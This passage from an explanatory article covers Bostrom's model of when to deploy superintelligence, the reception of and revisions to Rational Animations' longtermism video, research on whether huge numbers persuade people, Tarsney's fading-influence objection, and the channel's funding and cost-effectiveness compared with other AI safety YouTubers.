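| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Speeding up progress is usually better when risk is low, but high risk can justify waiting years to improve safety. The longest wait in the table is under 36 years, whereas on the total view, reducing risk by a single percentage point could justify waiting millions of years.

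The waits often lengthen when people care less about distant years. With a discount of 3% a year, the eight months become 2.6 years. The waits also lengthen if extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although it would leave their expected years unchanged.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the technology exists, when researchers can test the real system. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Old, ill or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret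 or military projects, and he says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The earlier paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and wanted to work out what it implies before combining it with anything else.

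## How the video was received and what its makers changed

Writer's post on the EA Forum has 36 comments but only 25 karma, the forum's tally of votes. Writer was disappointed by the score and suspected that the artistic style had put people off. One reader thought it more likely that people didn't know what to make of it. Hardly anyone in effective altruism had made animated videos with jokes in them, and a video for a large outside audience can do harm if it leaves a bad first impression.

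Most commenters liked the video. They found it fun and fairly professional, and one who had distrusted the channel's earlier videos thought this one was much better. Another had worried about seeing "longtermism" in the title of a video from such a new channel, because a poor introduction could turn many people against the idea, but was ultimately glad the video existed. This commenter was reassured that Miles had narrated it, since that meant at least one person with good judgement on the subject had seen the script.

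The harshest critic upvoted the post to encourage Writer to ask for feedback, but didn't want newcomers to see the video. The critic thought it introduced too many ideas and explained too few. Miles explains what a trillion is long after he has spoken of "trillions upon trillions" of lives, by which time anyone who needed the explanation is lost. The lengthening row of zeros on screen has no commas, which made the number look invented. The critic had no strong opinion on Writer's question of whether the video did more harm than good, and thought it more useful to ask whether a little extra work would have made it clearly better.

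### Do huge numbers persuade people?

The main dispute was about the number in the title. Aaron Gertler, a forum member who had discussed longtermism with dozens of people, thought that much smaller figures would make the same point without making viewers suspect hype. In his experience, most people accepted the long rows of zeros, but a few seemed to roll their eyes. He told Writer that he found it hard to picture anyone who would believe they could expect to enable a flourishing life for a trillionth of a penny, but not for a few cents.

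Writer asked whether people really do react badly to such numbers, and said that a YouTube video must above all avoid being boring. Writer was willing to accept more criticism in exchange for more engagement, as long as the content was correct. Gertler answered that his complaint was about engagement too. He suspected, though he admitted he was guessing, that many people find gigantic numbers dull. He would rather have seen more of what life in the future could be like, perhaps including the emulations that Writer had cut.

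Psychologists have tested some related ideas. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Someone who thinks mainly of the deaths will see the bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. Someone who thinks mainly of the lost future will see it between 80% and 100%, because survivors could rebuild. One group read a short reminder that humanity could have a long future if it doesn't go extinct. Another read that this future would be free of war, crime and depression. The table gives the share in each group who saw the bigger difference between 80% and 100%, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order:

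| Sample | No prompt | Reminder of a long future | Utopian future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |

This fits Gertler's guess quite well. A plain reminder doubled the share, and a description of good lives raised it further, both without astronomical figures.

But changing what people think about extinction doesn't necessarily change what they want society to do about it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. The 16% in Miles's narration falls between the two. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth,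 behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

The researchers then tried to shift these priorities by making the scale of extinction clearer. Before asking about human extinction, they asked half of the 1,000 participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. This comparison cut their median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when they weighed extinction risk against issues such as healthcare and education, they gave it hardly any more priority than the other half did.

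In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice questions, which is longer than the video. Most learned the method, but the trained group had the same priorities as untrained participants. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was also lower, 5% compared with 12%. This is discouraging for a script that relies on scale and expected value, although neither experiment was about the number of future lives.

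Vivid description has also had mixed results. According to *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, people feel less empathy for someone who will suffer in the future than for someone suffering now, and imagining the future person more vividly narrows the gap. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), vivid letters raised readers' empathy for future generations but did not detectably change their support for climate policy or how much they gave to charity.

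A more personal number may work better. For *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, researchers told half of their participants how many descendants they could expect over the next 250 years and had them weigh the needs of future generations before asking about costly climate policies. Anthropocene Magazine's *climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present with people* (2024) reports that this made people more willing to make sacrifices, but did not have this effect on men. *Longtermist education interventions increase concern for and action to protect future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2025) reports that teaching the ideas directly can also have some effect. Neither study compared a huge number with a modest one, so Gertler and Writer could both still be right about their own audiences.

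### What the makers changed

Writer took the criticism seriously, and found comments much less stressful than trying to interpret votes. In a forum update, Writer said the channel had new thumbnails that looked less like clickbait, having changed its titles some weeks earlier. The weaker of its two videos about digital circuits in Minecraft was no longer visible. The animator was also working on the cast. Gertler had counted 12 characters, excluding Bostrom, Ord and a recurring monk, and all of them looked white by default, including the people of 10,000 BC.

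Writer also removed effective altruism from the channel description and planned to associate the channel with the movement as little as possible. That way, a bad video would damage the movement's reputation less, and Writer could concentrate on improving. Writer could still name specific topics such as longtermism when really necessary, and expected to relax these limits later to have more impact.

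Later surveys suggest "longtermism" was the riskier word to keep. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 2,100 American adults how much they liked various terms and ideas from effective altruism. Longtermism did worst whether people saw the name, a one-sentence description or both. It also came last among about 1,200 British adults, well behind effective altruism, while reducing global catastrophic risks was among the most popular ideas. Rethink Priorities treats these as pilot studies and warns that a different description, or a full argument for longtermism, might do better.

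The two mistakes about Ord's estimate showed that the script had needed more readers. Writer considered posting drafts on the EA Forum or LessWrong before production, and planned to send scripts to the Centre for Effective Altruism's press team. One reader advised asking people with good judgement whether a video would do good if many people watched it, and using YouTube's figures to see whether many people did, rather than judging the videos by karma.

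### Can anyone predict effects a million years ahead?

By August 2022, the most-liked YouTube comment on the video was an objection that the world is too chaotic for anyone to know whether an action will turn out well a million years from now. The Forethought Foundation, which supported research on longtermism, had asked Writer for a video to accompany MacAskill's book, and Writer used it to answer the comment. In the new video, Rational Animations accepts that the objection is reasonable. It also concedes that the vastness of the future can't justify longtermism by itself, because people must also be able to improve future lives predictably. The first script had based strong longtermism on the number of future lives.

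Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, had already developed the objection in more detail. Chaos is one of his four reasons for doubt. The others are that experts often forecast politics and economics badly, that forecasts get worse as they look further ahead, and that hardly anyone in history has successfully predicted the effects of their choices even a few centuries later. He notes that some effects on the far future are easy to predict but don't matter. For example, light from a laser pointer aimed at the sky will still be travelling through space in a billion years.

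The version he examines most closely accepts that people can improve the world for a century or so, but holds that their influence then fades. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed. If later events wipe out a constant fraction *r* of the remaining influence each year, then

influence left after *t* years = e^(−*rt*).

When *r* is 0.1%, 37% of the influence is left after 1,000 years, and about one part in 22,000 after 10,000 years. If civilisation stays the same size, the total benefit over all time is proportional to 1/*r*. If people spread through space at a steady speed, the region they occupy grows with the cube of time, so the total benefit is proportional to 1/*r*⁴. Influence that fades ten times more slowly then has 10,000 times the total benefit, rather than ten times.

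Tarsney models each case more fully and concludes that longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world this result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Suppose the simple calculation includes a 1% chance that influence fades 100 times more slowly than one's best guess. If people are spreading through space, that possibility contributes 0.01 × 100⁴, or a million, times as much expected value as the best guess.

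The August video gives three replies to the comment. The first is that people have tried to affect the distant future before and succeeded. Thucydides wrote his history of the Peloponnesian War to last forever, and Shakespeare expected a sonnet to preserve the memory of a young man. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with the last payments due after 200 years. By then the funds had grown to $5 million and $2.3 million.

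These examples are limited evidence. Thucydides' work has lasted about 2,400 years, and a million years is over 400 times as long. The script also picks out successes without saying how many people tried and failed. A text can survive without making anyone's life better, so Shakespeare's success has something in common with the laser pointer. Franklin's is more relevant because his money paid for things, and Tarsney mentions a similar exception, the founders of family fortunes. Rational Animations also quotes John Adams, who expected American institutions to last for thousands of years, though they have so far lasted less than 250.

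The second reply is that some actions would do good in almost any future. MacAskill's example is replacing fossil fuels with cleaner energy. According to the script, air pollution causes 3.6 million early deaths a year, so the benefits start immediately. Clean energy also encourages technological progress, and coal left in the ground could help survivors of a future collapse rebuild industry.

That answers the claim that nobody can tell good actions from bad ones. It doesn't show that the far-future benefits are large compared with the near-term ones, which is what longtermists need. The coal helps after a collapse only if nobody has burned it before then. The script's general rule is also too simple, because it counts the futures in which an action turns out well without accounting for how much is at stake in each. An action that does a little good in 99 futures and causes a disaster in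 the hundredth could easily be a bad choice.

The third reply is that the present is unusually open to influence. If the economy kept growing by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would become 10⁸⁶ times larger, far more than the atoms within reach could plausibly support, so the current period of rapid change must end. People can also communicate with each other almost instantly wherever they live, which will no longer be possible if they spread to other stars. MacAskill compares civilisation to a ball rolling over rough ground, where a small push can decide which valley it comes to rest in.

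This is the best of the replies, because early influence would matter for a very long time if civilisation settled into a stable state. But the fading-influence objection is that it won't. The growth calculation shows that the economy can't keep expanding at its present rate, but not that the values and institutions in place when growth slows will last, or that anyone today can tell which changes to push for.

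The video gives little space to preventing extinction, the example that best suits its purpose. We can know that extinction is permanent without a detailed forecast, so preventing it avoids much of the problem with chaos. But the benefit lasts only until some later catastrophe, so Thorstad's point about risk in every later century still applies.

### What such videos achieve

Large audiences don't necessarily follow up on what they watch. In June 2022 the science channel Kurzgesagt released "The Last Human", a video about how many people might live in the future. It linked to an article on longtermism by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. *Kurzgesagt* (2022), an EA Forum thread about the video, includes the organisation's figures. After about 4.2 million views, 3,134 people (0.07%) had clicked through to the article, and 85 of those had subscribed to the newsletter. That was below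 the site's usual rate. Clicks are only a partial measure, though, since viewers can absorb an idea without following a link.

Rational Animations grew quickly after its first grant of $30,000. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, recommended two grants totalling $285,000 in November 2021 and another $1 million in May 2023. It first announced its February 2024 grant as €2.74 million (about $2.98 million) over two years. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024) now gives the official figure as half that, €1.37 million ($1,495,355), after a change in January 2025.

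These grants all funded videos about AI and its risks, as well as other topics such as rationality and effective altruism. By April 2025 the channel had 351,000 subscribers, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). The channel's description mentioned a team of about 40 and a particular focus on AI safety.

Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared the channel with others on the subject. For each one they estimated

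quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message,

and divided by the cost. The audience score is 1 for an average person and higher for viewers with more influence or resources. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys something important, relative to an average video by Miles. The message score runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the content matches what the evaluator most wants people to hear.

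Rational Animations ranked eighth with or without the quality scores. It reported spending $4,395,132. Abramovitch attributed the ranking mainly to cost, since the channel had spent more than all the others combined. The figures are averages over past spending, so they don't show what another dollar would achieve.

Commenters disputed nearly every part of the method. Jeff Kaufman doubted that value rises in proportion to viewing time, and thought he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour. Abramovitch replied that a very short video rarely leads anyone to act. Michael Dickens recalculated the ranking in three ways that gave more weight to the number of views, but Rational Animations came ninth out of ten each time.

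Michaël Trazzi, who runs two of the other channels, objected to Miles getting an audience score of 12 and Rational Animations only 4. He thought people named Miles first partly because Miles had started earliest and shows his face. Miles wrote that the comparison had overstated his funding and left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that it made his work look 12 to 15 times less cost-effective than it was. Errors that large make the exact order of the channels unreliable, though the high cost of Rational Animations is clear enough.

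A commenter called lilly objected, more basically, that counting minutes is like counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases they prevent. As some evidence of what viewers do, Trazzi cited a video by the small channel Siliconversations that urged people to email their political representatives about AI risk. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or 2.5%. Rational Animations worked with the same campaign group, ControlAI, on a video that drew 1.4 million views but far fewer emails. Trazzi attributed the difference to the Siliconversations video being entirely about sending the email, and added that the larger audience might later do useful things that are hard to measure. The script of the 2021 longtermism video ends without asking viewers to do anything.
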